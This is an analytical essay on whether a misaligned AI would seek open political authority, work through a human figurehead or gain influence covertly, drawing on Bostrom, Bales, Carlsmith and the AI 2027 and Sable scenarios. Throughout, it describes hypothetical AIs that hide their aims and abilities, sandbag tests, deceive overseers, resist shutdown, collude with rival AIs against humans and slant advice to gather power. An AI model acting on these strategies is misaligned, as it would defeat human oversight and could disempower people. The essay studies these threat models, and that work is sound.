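# Open Political Authority or Hidden Influence: Which Path Would a Misaligned AI Take?

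## The choice between open authority and hidden influence

A misaligned AI has goals that differ from those its developers and users intend. An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more AIs gain control that humans cannot take back. This worry dates back to at least 1951, when Alan Turing wrote about thinking machines that might surpass human abilities and take control.

People dispute whether a misaligned AI could gain political power at all. If it could, it might seek public authority openly, as an AI, work through the humans who hold office, or influence events without anyone noticing. Seeking authority openly would invite scrutiny and resistance. An AI that hid its role or aims would risk being discovered by people able to act on what they learned, and even if it stayed hidden, it would have no recognised right to rule.

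### Misaligned goals and the usefulness of power

Researchers use "misaligned" in several ways. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three: an AI may perform its tasks unreliably, worsen undesirable social trends, or pursue its own ends in a way that could lead to takeover. Takeover arguments concern the third sense. A language model that makes up a fact is misaligned in the first sense, but that is no reason to expect it to seize power.

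Even misaligned goals are mostly harmless. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the example of a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. Takeover would attract a system only if it cared far too little about humans losing power, or cared so much about something else that the loss hardly mattered. Training might produce wrong goals because developers reward a proxy for what they want, or because a system learns a goal that works in training but not elsewhere. In one experiment that Thorstad cites, an agent trained to open chests with keys came to value the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad argues that no known case comes close to the kind of failure the takeover argument depends on.

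(Talk of what an AI "wants" is shorthand for goals that explain its choices. It implies neither consciousness nor hostility, a point that Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make at length.)

The usual explanation for why a misaligned AI might seek power is instrumental convergence. As the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated it in 2012, some intermediate goals help with a very wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. These goals include staying in operation and gaining money, information and options, most of which are forms of power.

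*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) formalises the idea using decision theory. The paper models an agent whose final goals are unknown by giving it a random utility function that favours no outcome in advance. A goal is convergent, roughly, if such an agent is more likely than not to pursue it. In a toy case, one door leads to a choice between outcomes A and B, and another leads only to C. With random goals, the agent's favourite outcome is behind the first door two times in three, so it will usually choose the door that gives it more options.

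Tarsney concludes that the thesis holds "at least an element of truth", but he also proves that many options can't be ranked by power until we know something about the agent's goals. If one option leads to A or B and another leads to C or D, we can't predict which the agent will choose without that knowledge. The thesis gives sharper predictions when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. It may therefore explain why a misaligned AI would want total control, but it leaves open whether the AI would pursue it through a public following or through hidden influence, since each opens some possibilities and closes others.

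Thorstad raises the more fundamental objection that even if power would help an agent, it does not follow that the agent will pursue it, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He writes that he would find money useful but would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The objection seems right against anyone who derives power-seeking from intelligence alone.

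His other evidence is weaker. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give every living human tumours if its sole aim were to cure cancer quickly, and the model refused on moral grounds. The refusal is evidence that the model understands the moral problem, but it is poor evidence about the model's aims, since a system that was hiding its aims would give the same answer. Thorstad grants that a system trying to disempower people would hardly help itself by announcing the plan. Jha and colleagues describe the same incentive to hide the true objective until humans can no longer interfere.

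Nearly everyone who takes takeover seriously therefore expects a misaligned AI to hide its aims. It is much less obvious that the AI should also hide its existence or its influence, because doing so means giving up something useful.

### Legitimacy as a belief

An AI that chooses hidden influence gives up legitimacy. The sociologist Max Weber considered a regime legitimate when the people under it believe in its authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) lists his three sources of that belief. People may accept an order because it has existed for a long time, because they have faith in the ruler personally (Weber's "charisma"), or because they trust its legality. Weber thought that orders with this kind of support were more stable than those that rest on self-interest or habit. A power-seeker would want legitimacy because people who believe in its authority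 obey even when nobody is watching or paying them.

Whether a ruler has the right to rule is a separate, moral question. John Locke's test was consent, and later philosophers have proposed others. A tyrant with adoring subjects has legitimacy in Weber's sense but may fail all the moral tests. *Critical Responsiveness*, an essay on how the two ideas relate, opens by framing them as the questions of why people put up with others' power over them and whether they should. Here "legitimacy" always means people's belief that a ruler has the right to rule, and does not imply approval.

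The political theorist David Beetham objected that Weber's account leaves out people's standards. He argued that a power relationship is legitimate because it can be justified by people's beliefs, not just because they believe it is legitimate. This points to a practical weakness for a misaligned AI whose authority people accept because they think it serves them. If they discover its real aims, they will condemn it by their own standards and may quickly withdraw their support.

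An AI has no long tradition to give it legitimacy, but it might acquire legitimacy in other ways. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) traces AI's legitimacy to confidence in its design, apparent neutrality and demonstrated efficiency, and calls these "brittle foundations". *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) argues that users who think a system more competent than themselves may treat it as an authority even if nobody has formally given it that role. Both arguments are conceptual, and neither paper measures how far people would go in accepting an AI's authority. *Automatic Authorities* (2024) finds it extremely unlikely that an AI could ever be a morally justified authority, but people might still accept one that isn't.

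### Presence, power and aims

An AI can be overt or covert about at least three things: its presence (that an AI is acting), its power (how much it holds), and its aims (what it ultimately wants). Its strategy therefore need not be entirely one or the other.

A popular AI adviser may be openly an AI, but its final goals are unknown and its power is only partly visible. People can see that a minister consults it but cannot easily see how often the minister simply adopts its recommendation. When officials keep the formal power but in practice hand decisions to the AI, it has delegated authority, and there may be no public record of how much in total. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* similarly argues that AI systems can mask where control lies, so that the companies providing them keep more influence than the public knows about while human operators take the blame for failures.

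The two main terms overlap. The open path means seeking public authority or mass support while known to be an AI, whether or not the AI discloses its final aims. Covert influence means shaping decisions while hiding either the AI's involvement or its aims. An AI that campaigns openly as an AI for a cause it does not believe in is doing both.

| Path | Presence | Power | Aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full concealment | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
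| Trusted adviser | Open | Partly visible; the depth of reliance is not | Hidden |
| Human figurehead | Hidden from the public; the figurehead may know | Visible, but credited to the human | Hidden |
| Open popular movement | Open | Largely visible | Declared or hidden |

A figurehead is a human who holds the office or public role while an AI makes the real decisions. Each row of the table describes a type, and one AI could move between types. In the published scenario *AI 2027*, an AI conceals its aims until resistance would fail. Another scenario makes the chief executive of an AI company the figurehead, and the "memetic cocoon" scenario starts with open public support.

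An AI's presence, power and aims are not fully independent. If nobody knows an AI is acting, nobody can know how much power it has. But the public may know all about an AI's presence and power and still know nothing about its aims. Aims are probably also the easiest of the three to hide, because influence leaves traces in messages, money and decisions, whereas goals lie inside systems that researchers still find hard to interpret.

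It also matters whom the AI hides its influence from. A figurehead who knows the truth gains leverage over the AI that the public lacks, and might reveal the secret.

### Power that people hand over willingly

The adviser and the popular movement gain power because people give it to them, so this may not count as takeover. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, defines takeover as AI systems "actively seizing power" and disempowering humanity in the process. Most of his paper concerns the step from AI gaining power to humans losing it.

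That step needs a further argument. Bales distinguishes power-to, the capacity to do things, from power-over, the capacity to get others to do what they otherwise would not. A researcher who cures cancer gains power-to, and so do the patients. Instrumental convergence is a claim about power-to, so it does not follow that humans lose whatever power an AI gains. To reach that conclusion, one could argue, for instance, that an AI would seek power over people to use their labour or to stop them from shutting it down.

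Bales then separates three ways in which people can end up disempowered:

- *Domination*: someone holds illegitimate power over them ("illegitimate" in the moral sense, not Weber's).
- *Incapacitation*: they lose the ability to build good lives for themselves.
- *Disenfranchisement*: humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

In one of Bales's cases, humans keep most of Earth's resources and live well while AI systems run the rest of the galaxy. Nobody is incapacitated, but humans have no say in the broadest course of events. Bales leaves it somewhat open whether this counts as disempowerment.

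Bales's most useful example for willing handover is a basketball coach, which he takes from the philosopher Amy Allen. The coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their good, and so has power-over without disempowering them. A misaligned AI fits the example badly because, although it may have consent, it uses the power for its own ends. Bales thinks such power would plausibly be domination even where people benefit from it, but he notes that Allen's wording allows a more lenient reading. Robert Sparrow takes a stricter view in *Friendly AI will still be our master*. He argues that even a benevolent AI dominates us if it is able to interfere in our choices without regard to our interests, whether or not it ever does so.

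Bales also lists handover among the claims that would leave AI systems well placed to gain more power. Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, describes a spectrum from power that an AI grabs to power that people grant. At one end, an AI escapes from a secure laboratory with almost nothing. At the other, AIs already run the companies, courts and armies with everyone's agreement, and only then start to disobey. Carlsmith does not count voluntary transfers as "loss of control", his preferred term for takeover, but he does not consider a transfer voluntary if it depends on manipulation or coercion. He also says that an AI general that refuses to give the army back when asked has gone rogue, however it got the command.

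Other definitions of loss of control disagree about whether the loss must be permanent, as Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found in a report for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not clearly require permanence, while the International AI Safety Report describes a situation with no clear path to regaining control. The definition used here requires only that people be unable to take control back. Delegation alone does not meet it, as Sienicki and Sienicki also hold, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Legislatures have long delegated to agencies that know more than legislators do and may drift from their original purpose. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks to administrative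 law for rules that limit such delegation.

A willing handover of power becomes a takeover once people can no longer revoke it, even if they gladly agreed to it at first. Locke's account of consent supports considering this later stage as well as the initial agreement. On John Rawls's reading, Locke applied consent both to the founding of a political authority and to people's continuing judgement of how it performs, and people who can no longer withdraw have only the founding consent left.

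The definition here includes cases where people know exactly what an AI wants and give it irrevocable control anyway, while Carlsmith's usage excludes them. Such cases should be rare with a *misaligned* AI, since most people who knew its aims would refuse. Most willing handovers to such an AI would therefore depend on its hiding those aims, which makes the consent defective from the start. One exception is a faction that expects to profit and hands over power on everyone's behalf. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) raises an objection about digital platforms that also applies here: we have no authority to impose the burdens of our own consent on other people.

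Harder cases involve neither deception nor a seizure of power. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Carlsmith's essay imagines AIs with legal rights and alien goals that gradually gather most of the wealth and political power by lawful means. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through incremental AI development, without an abrupt takeover. Bales adds in a note that AI systems might steer civilisation by shaping what people believe and prefer, while humans formally remain in charge. He does not call this disenfranchisement, though he thinks it raises similar issues. This case is awkward for anyone who relies on consent, because the public would sincerely support the outcome.

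Bales also identifies a condition that much of the choice between openness and concealment seems to depend on. An AI has reason to seek power over people only if it is strong enough to get it and still has something to gain from human labour or to fear from human resistance. He calls this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". An AI below it cannot take over. An AI far above it could do without followers or concealment, because what people believed or suspected would matter little to it. Bales is unsure whether the zone exists, since any system able to overpower humanity might already be too capable to need or fear people.

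## The case for staying hidden until resistance would fail

The best-known takeover stories take place in Bales's Goldilocks zone, and in most of them the AI hides its aims until it has little left to fear from people. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Humans can still shut the AI down, retrain it or take away its computing power.
2. An open bid for power would give them a reason to.
3. The AI's power is growing, so a later attempt has a better chance than an early one, and the delay costs it little.
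4. The AI therefore does better to conceal its aims until humans can no longer stop it.

The case for waiting depends largely on the claim that delay carries little risk. While the AI waits, somebody may discover its aims, its developers may replace it with a newer model for ordinary commercial reasons, or another AI may overtake it. These risks grow the longer it waits, so its chances of success have to improve fast enough to make up for them.

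### Bostrom's two phases

Nick Bostrom gave the argument its standard form in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI systems that vastly exceed human intelligence in nearly every area. Productivity Readers' *Superintelligence* (2020) summarizes the relevant chapter, in which an AI takes over most of the work of improving itself and becomes strongly superintelligent. In the *covert preparation phase*, it develops a robust plan for its long-term goals and may hide its intentions so that its programmers do not shut it down. In the *overt implementation phase*, it is so capable that it no longer needs to hide, and it pursues its goals in full.

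In the second phase, Bostrom's AI acts overtly, but it does not take the open path because it does not ask anyone for authority or support. It stops hiding because people's reactions no longer matter to it, which puts it above the Goldilocks zone. On this account, a misaligned AI never has much use for legitimacy, because asking for it early would be dangerous and the AI no longer needs it once asking is safe.

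Bostrom's AI is also superintelligent before it starts preparing, so it is already far more capable than the people it has to fool. In later scenarios, the AI starts hiding when it is only somewhat more capable than its developers, so it is more likely to get caught.

Bostrom limits his conclusion to cases where the AI has no intellectual peers and humans have not arranged effective safety measures in advance. The first condition rests on his argument in an earlier chapter that a single AI project could get so far ahead of the others that it could achieve its goals on a global scale. Brundage (2015) mostly admires the book in his review, *Taking superintelligence seriously*, but thinks it "hardly settles the issue". He cites the economist Robin Hanson, who objected that intelligence is a collection of many separate skills with no single place to improve it, so one project could not plausibly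 improve vastly faster than the rest of the world. If Hanson is right, a hidden AI that waits gives other AIs time to improve as well.

Brundage also quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who suggested that AI research might hit a "wall" of growing complexity. Computers might then become as smart as humans, with quicker access to knowledge, and go no further. An AI in that position might never reach the point where it could safely stop hiding.

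### How long an AI could afford to wait

In *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that discussion of AI risk has focused too much on sudden takeovers. An advanced AI might be functionally immortal, so waiting decades would matter far less to it than to a human conspirator. It could use that time to gather resources, earn trust and embed itself in energy grids, finance, healthcare and supply chains, while its recommendations gradually shifted policy. Yampolskiy thinks human resistance would be negligible by the time it acted openly. He adds that evolutionary biologists and behavioural economists often treat patience as a sign of intelligence.

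Immortality gives an AI less reason to wait than it seems to. A stored copy of an AI can last indefinitely, but developers decide which AI gets to run, and they replace their models often. An AI that expects to lose its position within a year cannot wait for decades unless it escapes or gets a successor to share its goals, and attempting either risks exposure. Waiting also suits only some goals, since an AI that cared mostly about something happening next month would gain little from a stronger position in 2050.

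Yampolskiy's point about dependence seems more important. If people come to rely on an AI for their electricity and medical care, waiting strengthens the AI and also weakens the people who might resist. Shutting it down could become too harmful to accept long before it became impossible. People who discovered the AI's aims would then have to choose between tolerating it and losing the services it runs, so it might survive exposure and could stop hiding sooner than the four-step argument suggests.

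But to build that dependence, the AI has to be useful, prominent and present in many institutions, which gives many people the chance to notice when its advice serves somebody else's interests.

### Sable and its human helpers

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tell a much faster story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In their basic case for concealment, the AI needs very little cunning. Scott Alexander's review on his blog Astral Codex Ten describes their example of Mink, an imaginary chatbot whose makers trained it to maximise engagement and which ended up wanting something stranger. While Mink still works with humans, it says that it wants good conversations, because that keeps the company happy. Once it is superintelligent, it pursues what it actually wants. Alexander notes that Mink might not even realise it was lying, just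 as someone who had never heard of opioids could sincerely say she wanted only normal things. In that case, Mink would not yet have a secret plan for its developers to discover.

Sable, the AI in the book's longer story, does plan, and it hides its ability as well as its aims. When a fictional company called Galvanic tests it overnight on famous mathematical problems, Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis but chooses not to. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which compares the book with the group's own video version, quotes the reason that a proof "would earn Sable more attention than it wants".

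After its release Sable gathers money and influence through people. SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a study guide to the book, gives enough of the plot to show how little most of them know:

- Clients pay Sable for remote work in the belief that they have hired a human freelancer.
- Human proxies front its social media personas, and an intermediary keeps robots for it in a remote barn. They must know that they are acting for somebody, but they need not know for whom.
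- A virologist knows that an AI suggested his project. He believes he is making a beneficial virus that will cure several diseases, and he releases a deadly one.
- Neighbours whose antics help the outbreak along are carrying out a dare from an AI cult. They know that AI is involved, but presumably not what the dare is for.

Nobody in this list knows what Sable is trying to achieve, and most do not know that they are helping it. This protects Sable from exposure. When the authorities arrest the virologist, they find records in which his AI repeatedly warned him against the plan, and the investigation ends with him. Nobody in the network can threaten to reveal the truth, as a figurehead who knew it could. But Sable cannot count on anyone's loyalty. Its helpers work for pay, for company or by mistake, and none of them would defend it if they understood what it was.

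Sable has to act sooner than it might like. About five months after its release, other companies' AIs become its main worry. It sabotages several rivals but cannot reach some military laboratories, and it starts looking for ways to weaken human control while preserving the infrastructure it still needs. The resulting pandemic kills a tenth of humanity in six months. The survivors give every available chip to a version of Sable that designs individual treatments, and the shortage of workers ends all resistance to automation.

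By then Sable no longer hides its role as a doctor. Everyone knows that an AI is designing the cures, and everyone wants more of it. Only its aims and the origin of the disease are still secret. So even in a story with a great deal of hidden manipulation, the largest transfer of power goes to an AI that people can see and believe they need.

Sable's methods are poor evidence that a misaligned AI would choose covert influence over anything else. *The end is nigh*, The Spectator's review, called the book's argument urgent but "not well developed". Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that the details are illustrations and that only the ending is a prediction. On the book's website, in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they explain that they wanted "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario". They consider it entirely plausible that Galvanic would tell Sable to improve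 itself, in which case the story could skip from the overnight test almost straight to superintelligence, with hardly any hidden phase and no need for helpers.

### Agent-5 and the adviser's route to power

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) takes the political choice more seriously. Its AI considers openly seizing power, rejects the option and gives reasons. The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, through a series of increasingly capable AIs. The writers developed it by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and threw away many drafts. They call much of it guesswork, and compare predicting an AI more capable than any human to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

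Agent-4 is the first system to work against its makers. It appears in September 2027 as hundreds of thousands of copies doing AI research. Officials have already agreed on an emergency shutdown system for datacentres in case an AI goes rogue, but Agent-4 does nothing that would prompt them to use it. Kokotajlo and colleagues think an AI that appears loyal will receive more and more responsibility, including designing its successor, so it has little reason to escape.

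They admit that this could be wrong. An AI might try to escape if it doubted that it could pass on its goals, or if it expected only mild punishment for a failed attempt because its developers were in a hurry. Outside the datacentre it could also act faster, without waiting for human approval. But they think it more likely that somebody eventually noticing the escape would hurt the AI's chances more than these benefits would help them.

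In the scenario AI 2027, Agent-4 builds Agent-5 with a single goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4. By December 2027, Agent-5 advises powerful members of Congress, cabinet-level officials and military leaders, and almost everyone with access talks to it for hours a day. AI 2027 says that Agent-5 could plausibly launch an open coup at this point, and that the world is disrupted enough for it to manufacture a pretext. But humans could probably still "pull the plug", so it works within the existing political system instead.

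A footnote gives the calculation behind this patience. Agent-5's eventual goal is to use the resources of space, and by starting a few years later it would lose only a tiny fraction of what it could ever reach. If it attempted a coup and failed, it might lose nearly everything, because humans still have more physical power, including nuclear weapons. Reliability therefore matters much more than speed. This is a better argument for patience than immortality alone, since it explains why an AI with this particular goal would lose little by waiting. It would not apply to an AI with short-term goals, or to one that expected its position to get worse.

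Agent-5's influence during this period is mostly mundane. It slants its advice and trades favours, mentioning that some senator might support one proposal in return for help with another. It mostly follows the rules and breaks them only when it is extremely sure it won't get caught. A few people warn that it is gathering power, but nobody listens because their evidence is circumstantial and the public remembers that experts predicted earlier AI disasters that never came.

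By mid-2028 Agent-5 still needs human permission for high-level decisions, but the authorities almost always give it. This is close to pure delegated authority, and it means Agent-5 doesn't need legitimacy of its own. When a minister signs what Agent-5 has recommended, the order carries the minister's legal authority, and people obey it for the same reasons they have always obeyed ministers. Agent-5 therefore benefits from Weber's third source of legitimacy, trust in legality, without holding office.

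Officials also have selfish reasons to hand more over to the AI. In the scenario, people who refuse to use Agent-5 lose out to rivals who use it, and its users would barely be able to function without it. An official may therefore be unwilling to give it up even after seeing that the government relies too heavily on one adviser. And because so many officials consult copies of the same system, a colleague's second opinion may just repeat the advice they already received.

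The obvious weakness of this arrangement for the AI is that officials keep the formal power to end it. For some months, Agent-5 depends on them not wanting to. Kokotajlo and colleagues put humans' last plausible chance to keep control at about December 2027. After that, the economy and the armed forces grow more dependent on AI, and the officials' formal power becomes less effective each month.

Yet the AIs keep up the pretence past 2028. Consensus-1, a joint successor that the American and Chinese AIs design to serve themselves, waits until mid-2030 to turn on humanity. It keeps behaving well for more than two years after humans have probably lost, because it cares so much about succeeding and because people trust it more with each quiet week. In Bostrom's model, the AI stops hiding once hiding is unnecessary. In *AI 2027* the AIs hide for much longer, since by then they give up almost nothing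 by doing so. The long record of good behaviour would reassure the people living through it, even though they had probably already lost.

### Would a typical lobbyist's skill be enough?

Kokotajlo and colleagues say in an appendix that they avoided relying on almost magical powers of persuasion, and that they are not sure even a superintelligence could talk a typical person into anything it wanted. They claim the story would still make sense as written if Agent-5 were only as good at politics, strategy and charm as a typical corporate lobbyist.

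An ordinary lobbyist can do well with an audience that wants to say yes, and Agent-5 has one. The people who oversee it have already decided that things are probably fine, nothing bad has happened since, and they are worried about China and the voters.

But the claim is narrower than it appears. The same appendix lists advantages that no lobbyist has: Agent-5 gives better and faster advice than anyone else, and can produce supporting evidence at superhuman speed. It also talks to nearly everyone important for hours a day and learns what each of them is doing. And the people a lobbyist advises usually know that somebody is paying for the advice. So the story may need no more than average charm, but it does need an extraordinarily useful adviser with extraordinary access and hidden interests. Experiments that measure how well AI changes people's minds therefore test only part of the story.

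I would add one more requirement if this were an essay about lobbying, namely that nobody hires a competing lobbyist.

### The leak of October 2027

The plot of *AI 2027* is a good test of the argument for hiding, because the AI does not stay hidden. OpenBrain's safety researchers notice that Agent-4 seems to be working against them and write a memo. They want to suspend Agent-4 and go back to an older, weaker model. In October 2027 a whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times*.

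The reaction is what advocates of concealment would predict. Congress issues subpoenas, European leaders accuse the United States of creating a rogue AI, and a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company and government representatives. The concerned researchers tell the committee that continuing to trust Agent-4 carries a serious chance of AI takeover, but it votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

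The company makes some quick fixes, the warning signs go away, and Agent-4 carries on more carefully than before. The whole strategy is meant to prevent exposure, but when exposure happens, it sets the AI back very little.

Competition with China explains much of this. When the memo first circulates, DeepCent is only two months behind, and a pause might hand it the lead, an argument the committee also hears. By November, DeepCent is three months behind, and China's leader, frightened by evidence of misalignment, offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty. OpenBrain's leaders now treat being ahead as a reason to continue, asking the President why anyone would stop while winning.

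Still, rivalry cannot be the whole explanation. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote a second ending that branches off at the vote. China is just as close in that version, but public pressure and their own fears lead two of the ten committee members to switch sides, and the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. The company restricts communication between copies of Agent-4 and brings in outside experts. The isolated copies contradict one another when questioned, and their earlier lies become evidence against them. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, and people stay in control instead of going extinct as they do in the other ending.

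The vote is fictional, and neither count is evidence of what a real committee would do. But the two endings show how much the case for hiding depends on an assumption about institutions. The second step of the argument assumes that a warning would lead more or less automatically to a shutdown. In the scenario, a warning leads to a meeting, and the people there have other things to worry about. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog expects an even weaker response, in which evidence of misalignment is the day's headline and the public then goes back to its usual arguments.

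A government might be too afraid of its rivals to switch off an AI that its own experts distrust. This would strengthen the case for hiding in one way, because getting caught would be less dangerous for the AI. It would not need perfect secrecy, only enough doubt about the evidence for people who want to keep it running to feel justified. But the same fear would also make openness less dangerous, because the government might tolerate an AI that openly asks for more authority, particularly one that promises victory.

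The committee had only circumstantial evidence about Agent-4, whereas an open demand for control would leave much less room for doubt. An open request for a modest role, with the final aims still hidden, might leave plenty of room for doubt. *AI 2027* gives a fairly good reason for Agent-5 not to attempt a coup, but no comparable reason for it not to seek public popularity. Agent-5 does become popular when it is made available to everyone in 2028.

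### What changes when there are rival AIs

In *AI 2027*, one American company, OpenBrain, is well ahead of the others. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the same group, gives OpenBrain two American competitors only a month behind. OpenBrain's AI, Agent-4, also no longer accepts being shut down. In a comment on the new story, Daniel Kokotajlo, who led *AI 2027*, calls it a flaw in the earlier slowdown ending that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies".

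Agent-4 again starts by hiding and makes plans in case it gets caught. A whistleblower leaks the memo, as before. This time the government has another advanced AI, a competitor's model, Elara-3, and orders the two systems to examine each other. The results are ambiguous, but the White House decides it cannot keep running an AI that is more likely than not misaligned. It orders Agent-4's termination and allows Elara-3 to continue under strict controls.

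A rival thus makes exposure more dangerous, because it gives humans a capable examiner and, probably more importantly, a replacement. In *AI 2027*, shutting down Agent-4 meant taking a large step backwards, but here the country can do so and still have an advanced AI. The public is also already angry when the leak happens, because competition pushed companies to release powerful models early and one of them caused four deaths in a hospital.

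Once copies of it are beyond American control, Agent-4 contacts political leaders in several dozen countries without hiding its identity, which Agent-5 never does. It tells them that the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance, and it offers them a way to keep up. It says they need not trust it completely because they will be able to monitor it and switch it off. More than a dozen governments, including those of India, Brazil and Russia, reject American terms and begin using it cautiously for minor tasks.

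Agent-4 is now open about its presence and much of what it wants from people, but it lies about its aims and secretly stirs up hostility to the United States. Its appeal works mainly because countries other than the United States and China have no comparable AI and fear falling behind. The United States and China have good AIs of their own, so they lose little by rejecting Agent-4. An AI can therefore find supporters among those with the fewest alternatives, even after the most powerful government in the world has called it dangerous.

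The scenario doesn't show that competition caused this turn to openness, because it changes both the number of leading companies and Agent-4's willingness to fight. Agent-4 also makes its appeal only after it has been exposed and can no longer stay unnoticed, so it has little left to hide except its aims. An AI in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* might have tried the same appeal if that ending had been written to allow it.

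Competition more clearly shortens the wait. Agent-4 and its Chinese ally put their chance of a successful takeover at only 10%. They could gather more resources, but the United States has far more computing power and would soon make Elara-3 much stronger than either of them. Agent-4 could permanently lose its bargaining position by waiting a few months, whereas Agent-5 could treat a delay of a few years as negligible. Agent-4 first tries to provoke a war and, when the United States refuses to escalate, negotiates a division of the universe with Elara-3. Kokotajlo finds the pace a bit too fast and the outcome a bit too optimistic, though he says similar things happen quite often in the group's role-playing exercises.

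So the four-step argument works best for an AI whose advantage is growing. An AI whose advantage is shrinking may have to act, bargain or look for open support even though its chances are poor, because they will be worse later.

However, a rival AI may prefer making a deal with the hidden AI to warning humans, so rivals do not always shorten the wait. In *AI 2027*, only the Chinese system DeepCent-2 understands what Agent-5 is doing. It recognises the plan because it would do the same, and it makes a deal with Agent-5 against the humans. The Chinese AI in the later scenario also sides with Agent-4. Only Elara-3, whose goals are close to those of its developers, tries to convince people of the truth. Having several AIs makes hiding harder if at least one is willing to tell humans what it sees and those humans have some way of knowing which AI to believe.

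## The case for ruling through a human figurehead

Agent-5 in *AI 2027* gains power by advising many officials at once. An AI that relied on a single figurehead would need fewer people to cooperate, but it would depend heavily on that person.

### What a human front supplies

No major legal system treats an AI as a person, so an AI, unlike a human figurehead, cannot own a building, sign a contract in its own name or take anyone to court. Companies are legal persons, but they still need people to run them. Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, requires every director to be human.

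Public office is even harder for an AI to get on its own. Under the US Constitution, only a natural-born citizen aged at least 35 can be president. To hold the office itself, an AI would need a constitutional amendment, and it would have to win broad support for that amendment before it had any formal power. With a figurehead, it only needs an eligible person who follows its advice.

Government office also gives an AI an advantage over equally capable AIs outside government. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the AI strategy institute Forethought, explained why to Daniel Filan in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP. Suppose a head of state automates a government body with an AI loyal to him. His opponents may have good AIs too, but those AIs can only analyse and recommend, because they have no legal authority to act for the government.

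A figurehead may also bring charisma in Weber's sense, since a celebrated founder or popular politician already has followers. People who would be wary of an unfamiliar AI may accept its ideas from somebody they have admired for years.

A figurehead can also take the blame. If a policy goes wrong, voters remove the person who announced it, and they may well think they have dealt with the problem. But if the successor consults the same AI, it keeps most of its influence over policy.

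### Starting from lawful office

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is mostly about people who use AI to seize power, but much of its reasoning also applies to an AI that seizes power through people. It starts from the observation that even dictators need soldiers to fight for them, civil servants to carry out their orders, and workers to keep the economy going, and that any of these people can refuse. A ruler who could replace them with AI systems loyal only to him would no longer face that risk.

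Davidson distinguishes two kinds of coup. In a *military coup*, officers use force, or the threat of it, to remove a government suddenly and illegally. In an *executive coup*, a leader who already holds office gradually removes the limits on his power, for example by filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists. Davidson's clearest case is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades and was considered authoritarian by most observers by 2020, though it is hard to say on what day the coup happened.

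A military coup depends on what soldiers expect one another to do. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers mostly want to avoid bloodshed and end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to convince them that the coup has already succeeded, which is why they capture radio stations. A small part of the army can be enough if the rest don't know that their colleagues also object. But if the plotters can't create this impression, their failure is public. Even if they succeed, society may not cooperate. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it handed back power.

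An executive coup avoids a sudden break because the leader already holds office legally and can offer a legal justification for each step. Forethought counts more than 200 successful conventional coups between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies have rarely had military coups. Davidson thinks these democracies have recently looked much less robust against executive coups, and cites Hungary, where a leader has gradually removed checks on his power.

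Lawful office becomes even more useful once AI can replace soldiers. Forethought describes a head of state who insists that military robots obey him because he is commander-in-chief. Critics can object that this would let him stage a coup, but he can reasonably answer that he has legal authority over the armed forces and that nobody expected earlier drones to check whether an order was lawful. A president can therefore demand the AI's loyalty "in plain sight", while the head of an AI company can't make that argument and would have to keep the AI's loyalty to him secret. Davidson told Filan that somebody might discover such a secret loyalty five years later with a new testing method.

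This makes a president look like a better figurehead for a misaligned AI than a chief executive. The public could know that AI runs the army and much of the civil service, as long as everyone believed it obeyed the president. The AI would only have to hide that it was actually in charge.

The president, too, would have to believe the AI was loyal, since few leaders would knowingly give an army to a system with other aims. Forethought says that someone who used an AI for a coup without knowing it was misaligned might succeed only until the AI seized power itself. In Davidson's words, such a president would be "laying the groundwork for AI takeover".

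### The chief executive behind the president

AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* describes a president who rules in name only while the CEO of OpenBrain, the fictional company from *AI 2027*, holds the real power. The company's AI is loyal to the CEO, so the scenario as written is a human takeover.

In July 2027 the CEO fears that the government will push him aside once it understands how powerful AI has become. He wants a good future for humanity, and he likes being in control. In August he secretly has the company's AIs made loyal to him. The government then sets up an Oversight Committee, takes away his special access and leaves him with one vote among several. He loses less power than it seems, because Agent-4, the AI that the committee supervises, is working for him. When other members consider grabbing more power for themselves, Agent-4 exaggerates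 the risks until they give up the idea.

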